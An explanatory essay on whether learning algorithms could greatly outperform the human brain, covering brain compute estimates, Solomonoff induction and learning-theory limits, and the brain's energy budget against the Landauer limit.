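# Could learning algorithms greatly outperform the human brain?

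## What it means to learn better than the brain

A learning algorithm is the rule by which a system changes itself in response to experience. The rule is distinct from the knowledge it produces, so two people with much the same learning algorithm can grow up speaking different languages. The human brain has such a rule, or a family of them, and so do the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems. The brain's rule turns a newborn into a functioning adult on about 20 watts. Nobody knows whether that is close to the best any practical learner could do. Headroom is the gap between the brain and the best practical learner, usually expressed in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

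### Three senses of "outperform"

A machine might beat the brain on data efficiency, meaning it would reach the same skill from less experience. Current machines often have poor data efficiency. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player, so the two are not compared at equal skill, but the numbers give a rough sense of scale.

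A machine might instead beat the brain on compute efficiency, reaching the same skill with fewer operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total used for learning, while running compute is the rate of operations needed to use what was learned. For ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, Carlsmith gives about 10 billion FLOP to classify one picture and a billion times more to train the network. Data and compute also trade off, since a learner that goes over the same experience many times uses more operations but needs less data.

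Or a machine might have a higher ceiling, meaning that with the same data and the same number of operations as a brain, it would end up more capable than any person. This advantage need not accompany the other two. One learner might pick up everyday skills with very little data and computation but then level off, while another might start slowly but keep improving long after a person would have stopped.

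Energy efficiency measures how little energy a device uses per operation, so it is a property of the hardware rather than the learning algorithm. A machine could run a much better learning algorithm than the brain's and still use far more power.

### Neurons, synapses and learning

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the impulse can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists summarise the size of this effect as the synapse's weight. Weights change with the recent activity of the neurons on both sides, synapses form and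 disappear, and neurons alter how readily they respond. Much of what people call learning consists of these changes. Brains also use slower and more diffuse signals, including chemicals that spread through whole groups of cells.

### From synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for a report on how much computing the brain does, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The approach he trusts most, the mechanistic method, is to count the signals that pass between cells and estimate how many FLOP a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each.

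By most estimates, a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, so the whole brain has 1e14 to 1e15 (1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). Many older estimates assumed that each synapse receives about 100 impulses a second. Carlsmith thinks that is far too high, mainly because impulses use energy. On one calculation he cites, an average of only 1.8 impulses per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He settles on 0.1 to 1 per second. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic operations per second, where a synaptic operation is the effect of one impulse passing through one synapse.

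In the simplest model, reproducing one such operation takes one FLOP, in which a computer adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Real synapses are more complicated. For instance, the channels that let charge into the cell open and close over time, and one engineer estimates that reproducing this alone takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith therefore allows 1 to 100 FLOP per operation.

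| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Impulses per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per synaptic operation | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 1e13 | 1e17 |
| FLOP over 30 years (about 1e9 seconds) | 1e22 | 1e26 |

Budgeting 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" to fire gives the same range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers the changes involved in learning too, though he acknowledges that this is less certain. He leaves out the slower kinds of signalling because he thinks they would add little to the total, however important they are to the brain.

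Every input to this calculation can be disputed. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues for low estimates of 1e14 synapses, because most brain cells have fewer connections than the large cortical neurons people usually count, and about 1 FLOP per synaptic operation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human ability in every area.) He regards 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. One research group, however, needed a sizeable artificial network to predict the firing of a single simulated neuron. If every neuron required that, the brain's total could reach 1e21 FLOP/s.

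Carlsmith checked the figure in three other ways, with results that Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his own shorter account, sets out:

- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do and scales up. An early estimate for the retina, the light-sensitive tissue of the eye, gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the whole brain; newer neural-network models of the same tissue give 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Nobody knows how well the retina stands in for the rest.
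- The limit method starts from the brain's 20 watts and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. An ideal computer on that budget could do about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling on what the brain's tasks require, since brains need not compute in FLOP-like steps.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information about. One such comparison points to between 1e16 and 3e17 FLOP/s and another to 1e14 or less, and Carlsmith vetted neither.

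He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He also warned that his interviewees may have leaned towards low figures and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

More importantly for the question of headroom, Carlsmith also warns that none of these methods estimates the minimum computation needed for the brain's tasks. He compares his position to that of someone who wants to build a bridge and knows of only one existing bridge over the river. The builder can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but finding the minimum requires knowing about bridges in general. Similarly, 1e15 FLOP/s is an estimate of what it takes to imitate the brain well enough, and a better algorithm could need much less.

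Better algorithms might also save little computation. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If so, those tasks require nearly as much computation as imitating the brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

### A lifetime of learning

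Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so at 1e15 FLOP/s a brain uses about 1e24 FLOP. This is the common figure for the compute used in lifetime learning, meaning what one person learns from birth onwards. We can multiply this way because Carlsmith counts learning new things among the tasks a brain performs, so his FLOP/s estimate already includes the compute for learning.

Multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by a known number of seconds leaves the same four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the lifetime total, which ranges from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Someone who takes the possibility of 1e21 FLOP/s seriously has to allow for a total of 1e30 FLOP. The choice of cutoff age matters very little by comparison, since counting twenty years instead of thirty lowers the total by a third.

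The figure became well known through Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, who used it in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. According to Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra assumed that machines would learn less efficiently than brains, by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because many AI models already needed far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. This raised the middle estimate to about 1e27 FLOP. Even then, she gave this method only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast. One reason was that it conflicted with estimates, based on the neural networks of the day, of how large a model would have to be and how much training it would need. Another was that 1e24 FLOP would have cost about 10 million dollars in 2019, and companies that could easily have paid that had not produced transformative AI.

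Byrnes answers that no company can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 goes in the wrong direction. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of the computation needed for something like the simulation. Programmers who understood the brain's method could write it directly for silicon, which should take fewer operations. This is persuasive given its assumptions, which Byrnes states openly but does not fully hold. They are that the brain's learning algorithm differs fundamentally from today's neural networks and that people will one day work it out. If they never do, Cotra's penalty could be about right, or too small.

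Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP, more than the lifetime figure for the brain. That alone does not show which learner is more efficient, because PaLM and a thirty-year-old had different experience and learned different skills.

Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain then does in a year of work. Extrapolation from language models has given a corresponding ratio of several hundred million for AI. One proposed explanation for the difference is that a human-sized brain would ideally keep learning for millions of years, but people die long before that. If so, lifespan limits human learning at least as much as the algorithm does. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

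### What any comparison mixes together

Brains and machines differ in their algorithms, hardware, priors and data all at once. The algorithm is the rule that turns experience into changed behaviour. The hardware determines how many operations the learner can perform each second, how much it can store and how much energy it uses. The priors are the learner's assumptions before it sees the data in question, whether inherited or learned earlier. The data are the learner's experience, including both its quality and its amount.

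Suppose a child learns to recognise giraffes from a single picture and a neural network needs a thousand. The child may have the better algorithm, or the difference may come from priors, since the child has already spent several years looking at animals and has a visual system that evolution shaped. To judge the algorithm, an experimenter has to hold the other three factors fixed, or at least estimate what they contributed.

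### Two schools of thought

Byrnes describes two camps, one of which expects machines to eventually do far better than the brain per operation. People in this camp argue that evolution kept whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce at the time, and hardly selected for the ability to write software or invent technology. They think a designer who aims at those tasks directly should be able to beat the brain, which became capable of them by accident.

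People in the other camp expect machines to lag for a long time. They think evolution gave the brain finely tuned machinery, so a newborn resembles a learning algorithm that has already trained on millions of lifetimes. The 1e24 figure counts only one of those lifetimes. If people can learn from little data mostly because of inherited priors, engineers have to rediscover or replace those priors, and a person's apparent data efficiency is weak evidence about the brain's learning rule.

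A person could consistently hold both positions, since one is about where machines end up and the other is about how long they take to get there. Byrnes mostly rejects both. He accepts that some tuning is inherited but thinks a small team could reproduce it by trial and error. When others propose better ways to organise intelligence, he tends to find that brains already work that way or have the better design. He estimates that obvious waste, such as circuitry for smell, accounts for perhaps a factor of two. He leaves more room for gains from the material, since silicon may suit the brain's algorithm much better or much worse than neurons do.

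### Why the answer matters for AI

If the brain is far from the best feasible learner, AI could improve a great deal without new chips. Suppose a data centre can run a thousand human-level systems, each as compute-efficient as a brain. If better software made them a thousand times more efficient, the same data centre could run a million, or perhaps a smaller number of much more capable systems. Some guesses go much further. Byrnes thinks one gaming PC from 2023 would probably run a human-level mind, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a home computer from 1995 could.

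The concern becomes more pressing once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls runaway improvement from advances such as better architectures, training methods and data a "software intelligence explosion". This could happen faster than society can prepare because it would not have to wait for new factories, which take years to build. Its speed would depend on how hard each improvement was to find, and its extent on how much room for improvement there was. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already near its practical physical limits, so he expects a slower rise.

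Estimates of that limit are still little more than informed guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* based its estimate on interviews about ways to improve on the brain's efficiency and how large each gain might be, followed by reviewers' comments on the results. Its author has since called such estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a fair range would be much wider than the paper's, with more probability on very dramatic outcomes.

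## Mathematical theory: ideal learners and the cost of approaching them

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, described a near-ideal learner that would require unlimited computing power. It can learn any pattern a computer program could generate, and the amount of data it needs depends on the length of the program. In theory it is far more data-efficient than any brain, but no machine can run it. Its implications for how far learning algorithms could outperform the brain depend on how closely a practical machine could approximate it and how many operations that would take.

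### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff treated all learning as prediction. The learner receives a string of bits (zeros and ones) and, after each bit, gives a probability that the next one will be a 1. Pictures, sounds and text can all be encoded this way.

A program that prints the string so far is a possible explanation of it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, because no program does much better than listing the results. Switching between two programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string, as Shane Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* This is because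 a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other.

Solomonoff's learner starts with every program and gives each a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the probability of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. These weights are the learner's prior. As data arrive, the learner drops the programs whose output disagrees with the data and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose only three programs survive, one of 10 bits that predicts a 1 and two of 12 bits that predict a 0. The shorter program has four times the weight of each of the others, so the probability of a 1 is 4/6, or about 67%.

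A simple case shows why this learns quickly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data without any randomness. The program starts with a weight of 2^-1000 and keeps it, because its predictions are never wrong. The probability that the learner gives to the whole string therefore cannot fall below 2^-1000. That probability is the product of the probabilities for each bit in turn, so it at least halves whenever the learner gives the correct bit a probability of a half or less. This can happen only about 1,000 times, however long the string is.

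Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound in terms of total error, which is the sum of the probabilities that the learner gave to the wrong bit at each step. For a source with a k-bit program, the total error is at most k × ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 plus the constant when k is 1,000.

If the source is partly random, even a perfect learner cannot foresee every bit, so it is fairer to compare a learner's predictions with the true probabilities. Solomonoff published a bound for this case 14 years after his original proposal, as Marcus Hutter recounts in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. In its modern form, the bound says that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have an expected total of at most k × ln √2 plus a constant. For a source with k = 1,000 bits, that is about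 347 (ignoring the constant), so on average no more than about 34,700 predictions would ever miss the true probability by 0.1 or more.

That constant depends on the programming language in which the learner measures length, and as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes, a sufficiently poor choice of language makes the error bound arbitrarily large. In our world, a language that could express "solid objects persist" in a one-word instruction would suit a learner much better than a language that needed a million bits. So even the ideal learner has a prior that somebody had to choose, and some of what looks like the merit of a learning rule may come from a good choice of language.

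The program also has to generate everything the learner sees, including the parts that do not matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider the task of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is short, but a realistic program for producing films would be enormous, and the usual bound depends on the length of both. They prove another bound that depends only on the rule, provided the rule runs within a fixed time limit. For squared errors, this bound grows as k³ × (log k)⁴, where k is the length of the rule in bits. For a 1,000-bit rule that is about 1e13, multiplied by an unknown constant, where the usual bound gave 347. The sum of unsquared errors can even grow without limit, though very slowly. An upper bound may be loose, so the ideal learner could do much better than this. Still, the usual guarantee does not cover labelling messy input correctly, which is one of the most familiar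 kinds of learning.

### Why nobody can run it

Some programs eventually stop printing bits but keep running forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs, so Solomonoff's learner could never finish adding up the programs' predictions.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed either. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated in a weak sense. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes it as "limit computable", which means that a procedure can keep improving its estimate and eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when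 it has.

Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, uses a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs to predict how its environment will respond to each possible action, then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Like the ideal learner, AIXI is incomputable. In a note in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter describes a version that a computer could run, which he says is superior to any other agent limited to time t and size l. Its running time is of the order of t × 2^l. To compete with agents only 1,000 bits long, it would need about 10^301 times their time limit.

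### Levin search

The same exponential growth in computing time appears in Levin search, a method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised for problems whose answers are easy to check. Levin search runs all programs at once, gives each a share of the computer's time equal to 2 to the power of minus its length, and checks their outputs until one solves the problem. Finding a good model of some data is roughly this kind of problem, since a computer can check a model by comparing its predictions with the data.

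If a program of length l solves the problem, Levin search solves it too, in at most 2^l times as long (counting the time for checks). This factor stays the same as the problem gets bigger, so if we ignore constant factors, as computer scientists often do, Levin search is as fast as the best program, even if nobody knows what that program is.

In practice, the constant factor is too large for the guarantee to be useful. For a 100-bit program, it is about 1.3e30. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and few interesting programs are that short. Even if the program needed only one operation, the guarantee would allow for a search of about 1e30 operations, roughly a million times the brain's lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP.

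Hutter found a way to avoid the multiplication. His algorithm spends 10% of its time listing mathematical proofs in search of faster programs for the same problem, 10% working out how long those programs would take, and 80% running the fastest one found so far. It needs at most about five times as long as the fastest program with a provable, easily computed time limit, plus a fixed start-up time. But Hutter calls the constants "tremendous". The start-up time doubles with each extra bit in the proof it must find, so a 100-bit proof would push it above 1e32 steps, and real proofs are far longer.

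He also mentions Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and nobody has shown that ordinary learning is like them. Still, the theorem means that a best practical learner is not guaranteed to exist in every case.

All of these are blind searches, and a cleverer method might avoid most of the computation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys work on when that is possible. One result is that if a fast algorithm could estimate how far short programs with a time limit can compress a given string, there would also be a fast general predictor for sources that such programs can produce.

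That predictor might still need much more data than the ideal learner. For 90% of predictions to come within 0.1 of the truth, the ideal learner needs around a thousand bits of data per bit of the source's program, ignoring constants and logarithms. The known guarantee for the fast method requires about 100 billion. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem, so the difference may come from the proof rather than the task. Another version needs no more data than the ideal learner, but its running time rises steeply as the permitted share of bad predictions shrinks.

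The bigger obstacle is the "if". A fast algorithm of that kind would also break the codes that protect bank accounts and messages.

### No simple learner can learn everything

Legg proved that no short, elegant program can do most of what Solomonoff's learner does. For any computable predictor, one can write a second program that runs it to get its prediction for the next bit, then prints the opposite bit. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor itself.

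A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more itself. This holds even for predictors with unlimited time and data, and versions of the theorem hold when complexity includes running time or memory. Legg also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that a particular predictor is powerful, so there may be very general learners whose generality nobody can prove.

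The theorem is bad news for anyone hoping to find a single neat formula for intelligence, but it does much less to limit how far learning algorithms could outperform the brain. Legg shows that a program only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. For a million bits, the excess is about 40 bits plus a constant. Length is therefore not a serious obstacle, and software engineers can write long programs anyway. Legg's program is hopeless in practice, since it runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and needs a built-in number that nobody can compute. The brain is also subject to the theorem, and there is no reason to think that the world is full of sequences designed to defeat one particular predictor. Even a simple learner can predict some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 succeeds on any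 sequence that eventually settles into zeros, however complicated the beginning.

People sometimes use the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s, to argue that no learner can be better than another in general. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to two of three yes-or-no questions. Of the eight possible patterns of answers, two remain, one with "yes" for the third question and one with "no". If every pattern was equally likely, any method of guessing the third answer will be right half the time. The same holds for a million questions, so averaged over all possible worlds, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen.

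The no free lunch theorem depends on giving every possible world the same probability. Almost all of those worlds are noise. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them. Our world must be more regular than that, since brains and neural networks can learn from it. The theorem does not apply to Solomonoff's prior, which favours worlds that short programs can generate. The theorem does show that every successful learner relies on some assumption about the world, but it doesn't settle whether the brain's assumptions, or the way it uses them, are close to the best for our world.

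### Enough data but not enough time

Results on the hardness of learning are more informative about compute efficiency. They concern simple patterns that no known algorithm can find in a reasonable time, even though the data contains plenty of evidence for them.

A learner that has to find a hidden rule 1,000 bits long has about 2^1000 candidates to choose from. A rule that is wrong on 1% of cases has a probability of about e^-704 of fitting 70,000 random examples without a mistake. Multiplying that by the number of candidates shows that the chance of any such rule fitting them all is below one in ten thousand. So 70,000 examples are enough, and any rule that fits them all is almost certainly at least 99% accurate. Finding one by checking the candidates one at a time, however, would take about 10^301 attempts.

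There is a shortcut for learning some rules, but there is strong reason to think that others have none. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a fast method for learning arbitrary logical formulas from examples would break RSA, a widely used code. Anyone can produce examples for a public-key code like RSA by encrypting messages of their own choice. A short secret rule turns each encrypted message back into the original, so a learner that could work out this rule from the examples could break the code.

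Goldberg and colleagues make the argument in a very general form. Modern cryptography uses functions that are quick to compute with the key but look random to anyone without it. Suppose a learner sees some examples of such a function and has to predict its output on a new input. If the function were truly random, the learner would be right only half the time. If it did noticeably better on the cryptographic function, its success could be used to tell the two apart, and the cryptography would not be secure. So if secure cryptography exists, every fast learner will fail to do noticeably better than guessing on some pattern that a small circuit can compute. Nobody has proved that secure cryptography exists, though most computer scientists believe it does.

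Learning parities with noise is a simpler example. Each input is a row of 1,000 bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. If every label is correct, each example gives one equation, and a computer can use school algebra to find the subset from a little over 1,000 examples with roughly a billion operations. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, a few thousand examples are still enough to identify the right subset, since it agrees with about 90% of the labels and every other subset agrees with about half. But the algebra no longer works, because a single wrong equation spoils the solution, and the running time of the best known algorithms grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

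Solomonoff's learner would solve the noisy problem from a few thousand examples, but as far as anyone knows, no learner that could be built could do enough computation to solve it at all.

These theorems are limited to the problem of learning every pattern in a large class, including the hardest ones. Goldberg and colleagues point out that they do not conflict with the success of machine learning, because the algorithms in use are not guaranteed to learn every such pattern. The theorems do not favour the brain either, since it also cannot crack RSA by looking at examples. Neither brains nor algorithms can learn cryptographically hard patterns, so better algorithms would not help with them. No one knows how many of the useful patterns in science, language or engineering are this hard. If a large share are, Solomonoff's bounds greatly exaggerate what better algorithms could achieve.

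### Cannell's model-counting argument

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell uses this kind of theory to argue that the brain and deep learning both already belong to the best possible broad class of learners. He reasons that a learner with a memory of size M can hold at most about M models of the world at a time. Each bit of data lets it discard about half of them and replace them with new ones. After T steps it has examined about M × T models, so total compute limits how many it can examine. If the models that predict well are spread evenly through the space of possible models, prediction error should then fall as a power law in compute. Deep learning already follows power laws of this kind, and he concludes that the brain does too.

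Cannell's counting argument is fair for a learner that tests models one at a time, but good algorithms often handle huge numbers of models at once. In the parity problem without noise, there are 2^1000 possible subsets, and a billion operations rule out all but one. Adding noise removes this shortcut, and then Cannell's argument looks much more accurate. Backpropagation also improves on testing models at random, because one pass computes which way to adjust every connection in a network, using only a few times the computation needed to run it. So the argument holds for problems without exploitable structure, and it is hard to say in advance which problems those are.

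The assumption that good models are evenly spread, which Cannell states but doesn't defend, has a similar weakness. If good models tend to lie near other good models, a learner that finds a decent one can improve it step by step, and a learner with a better prior can start its search in the right region.

Even if every step of the argument were right, its conclusion would leave room for learners far more efficient than the brain. Suppose two learners follow power laws, with one's error falling as compute to the power of -0.05 and the other's as compute to the power of -0.1. To halve its error, the first needs about a million times more compute and the second about a thousand times more. Two learners with the same exponent can also differ by any constant factor, so one could be a million times more efficient than the other even if both belong to the same "broad asymptotic complexity class",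 in Cannell's phrase. Cannell also infers the brain's curve, which nobody has measured.

### How much physics is in three frames of video?

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is the best-known informal argument for very large gains in data efficiency. In it, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, receives about 4 million bits over a month and a half and then has ten years to study them before the next batch. By the third batch, it has worked out most of the physics of the senders' world.

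In our own world, Yudkowsky writes, a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly from evidence and watched a falling apple by webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people, even Einstein, have come nowhere near using data that efficiently.

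To explain an image, a learner has to describe the camera, the apple, the planet and the light as well as state the laws. The equations of general relativity might take less than a kilobyte to write as a program, while a single image can hold megabytes, which seems to support him. But describing the scene takes many more bits than the equations, so a cruder law that makes the scene easier to describe could easily give a shorter total description.

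titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, replies as a computational physicist that a few frames fit far too many theories. An apple falling at a steady acceleration is what we would see if masses attract each other. We would see the same thing if the ground pulled on all objects equally, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory is actually at a disadvantage, because it requires an unseen mass some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. The attraction between them is around 2e-12 newtons, while titotal estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, ten billion times greater.

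Once the learner knows that the apple accelerates steadily, more video adds almost nothing. Physicists chose general relativity over Newton's theory because of precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the sun, and a webcam pointed at an apple records neither. titotal also reveals that the article's two sample pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer-generated. The programs that made them did not contain general relativity, so a learner that confidently inferred it from the pictures would have been wrong.

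titotal is right about what the learner could come to believe. Yudkowsky's literal claim is weaker, though, and harder to refute. Solomonoff's learner gives some weight to every program from the start, so general relativity is always under consideration in a sense, and titotal acknowledges that the passage could mean something like this. On that reading, the claim implies little about what the learner could do with its hypothesis.

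The story is more convincing on its broader point. People often do fail to extract what is in their data, and could extract more with more thought. But in Yudkowsky's story the best minds on Earth work for ten years on each frame, and his theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power. The learner he describes needs less data because it uses enormous amounts of compute.

### What the theorems leave open

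In principle, a learner could be much more data-efficient than the brain. A program of a few hundred bits can produce a stream of numbers that looks random to any person, however long they study it. Solomonoff's learner would predict the stream almost perfectly after a few hundred mistakes. For some of these generators, including simple ones used in older programming languages, an ordinary computer can do the same with known algebra after a handful of outputs. For cryptographic generators, nobody knows a method that would finish within billions of years. The limit on the number of mistakes Solomonoff's learner makes is about the same for both kinds, because both are short programs.

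Other limits on data apply to every learner. For example, forecasting the weather further ahead takes exponentially more measurements, however clever the forecaster is. Kaj Sotala discusses such limits in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and sensibly points out that their existence is no reason to think people are close to them.

The theorems give no comparable guarantee for compute efficiency. The guarantees for the general methods require computation that scales as 2 to the power of a program's length, and the hardness results apply to whole classes of patterns, not to the particular things that people learn. No theorem gives the minimum number of operations needed to learn to speak, do physics or run a company, and mathematicians are very far from being able to prove one. This mathematics is consistent with the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s being either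 a million times more than its tasks require or close to the minimum.

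## Physics and the brain's energy budget

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, although mathematics sets no minimum number of operations for learning. Yudkowsky and Cannell have both used this energy minimum to argue about how much the brain could be improved on. Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses roughly a million times more energy than physics requires, while Cannell thinks it uses about ten times more. Most of the difference comes from what each of them counts as a physical limit.

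### The Landauer limit

In 1961, as Physics World recounts, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two (0 or 1) to one (0). Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the number of possible states of the surroundings must increase to compensate, which means they warm up.

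At body temperature the minimum is about 3e-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. This is so little heat that nobody managed to measure it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first experiment to measure it, in which physicists trapped a tiny bead in two wells made by a laser and tracked it as it flipped between them.

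At this minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7e21 erasures per second. If the brain performs 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic operations per second, the upper part of Carlsmith's range, it has enough energy for 7 million to 70 million erasures per operation.

Although that looks extravagant, the comparison is incomplete without knowing how many bits a synaptic operation must erase. The limit also applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle avoid it. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Charles Bennett began studying such "reversible" algorithms in 1973, and later papers worked out the trade-offs they require between time and memory. Brains are irreversible, as are ordinary computers, which constantly overwrite old results.

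### Where the brain's energy goes

A resting neuron keeps sodium ions (charged atoms) outside its membrane. When it fires, sodium rushes in along the whole length of the axon, and molecular pumps must then push it back out. More ions enter the receiving neuron at each synapse that the impulse activates. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell.

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin added up this energy use for rodents in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (2001). They estimated that impulses account for 47% of the energy used for signalling, and the effects on receiving neurons for another 34%. Keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes only 13%, so a silent neuron uses much less energy than one that fires often.

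In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie estimated how much energy one impulse uses in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and compared it with the cortex's known energy use. He concluded that the energy budget may allow fewer than 1% of cortical neurons to be substantially active at the same time.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the budget differently in 2021, in *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex*. They define computation as the work a neuron does to combine its inputs, and estimate that it uses about 0.1 watts across the whole cortex. Sending the results to other neurons uses about 3.5 watts. All three budgets are calculated from measured quantities, and the split between computation and communication depends on which processes one counts as computation.

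These energy requirements restrict the learning algorithms that a brain can use. An algorithm that needed most neurons to fire at once, or to exchange detailed signals with distant neurons after every experience, would use too much energy however well it learned. The best algorithm for a 20-watt brain may therefore be worse than the best algorithm for a machine that can use more power.

Moving information takes a lot of energy in chips too. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that if a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) simulated a brain-sized neural network with its memory 3 centimetres away, fetching the connection weights 100 times a second would alone take about 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use because each synapse both stores and applies its weight, so only the signals between neurons, which are far fewer, have to travel. This design is very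 good at saving energy, even if the brain's parts are far from ideal.

### Food, birth and heat

The brain's twenty watts come to about 410 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors had to find even when they weren't thinking hard. Cannell notes that brain tissue uses about ten times as much power as the same amount of other body tissue, and that the human brain is three times the size expected for a primate of our build. He suggests that the benefits of language and culture made up for the need for extra food. One commenter on the dispute adds that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits brain size independently of energy.

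Larger animals can support larger brains. By Cannell's figures, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons and a person about 80 billion, although the person has more in the neocortex (20 billion against 6 billion), the part of the cortex most associated with reasoning. Evolution may have stopped enlarging the human brain because the need for more food and the dangers of birth outweighed the benefits, rather than because a larger brain would not have learned better.

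Energy probably explains the brain's slowness as well. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips switch around a billion times a second. Cannell calculates that brain-like hardware using 10 watts at the brain's speed would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster. A person would have to eat about 200,000 kilocalories a day to supply that.

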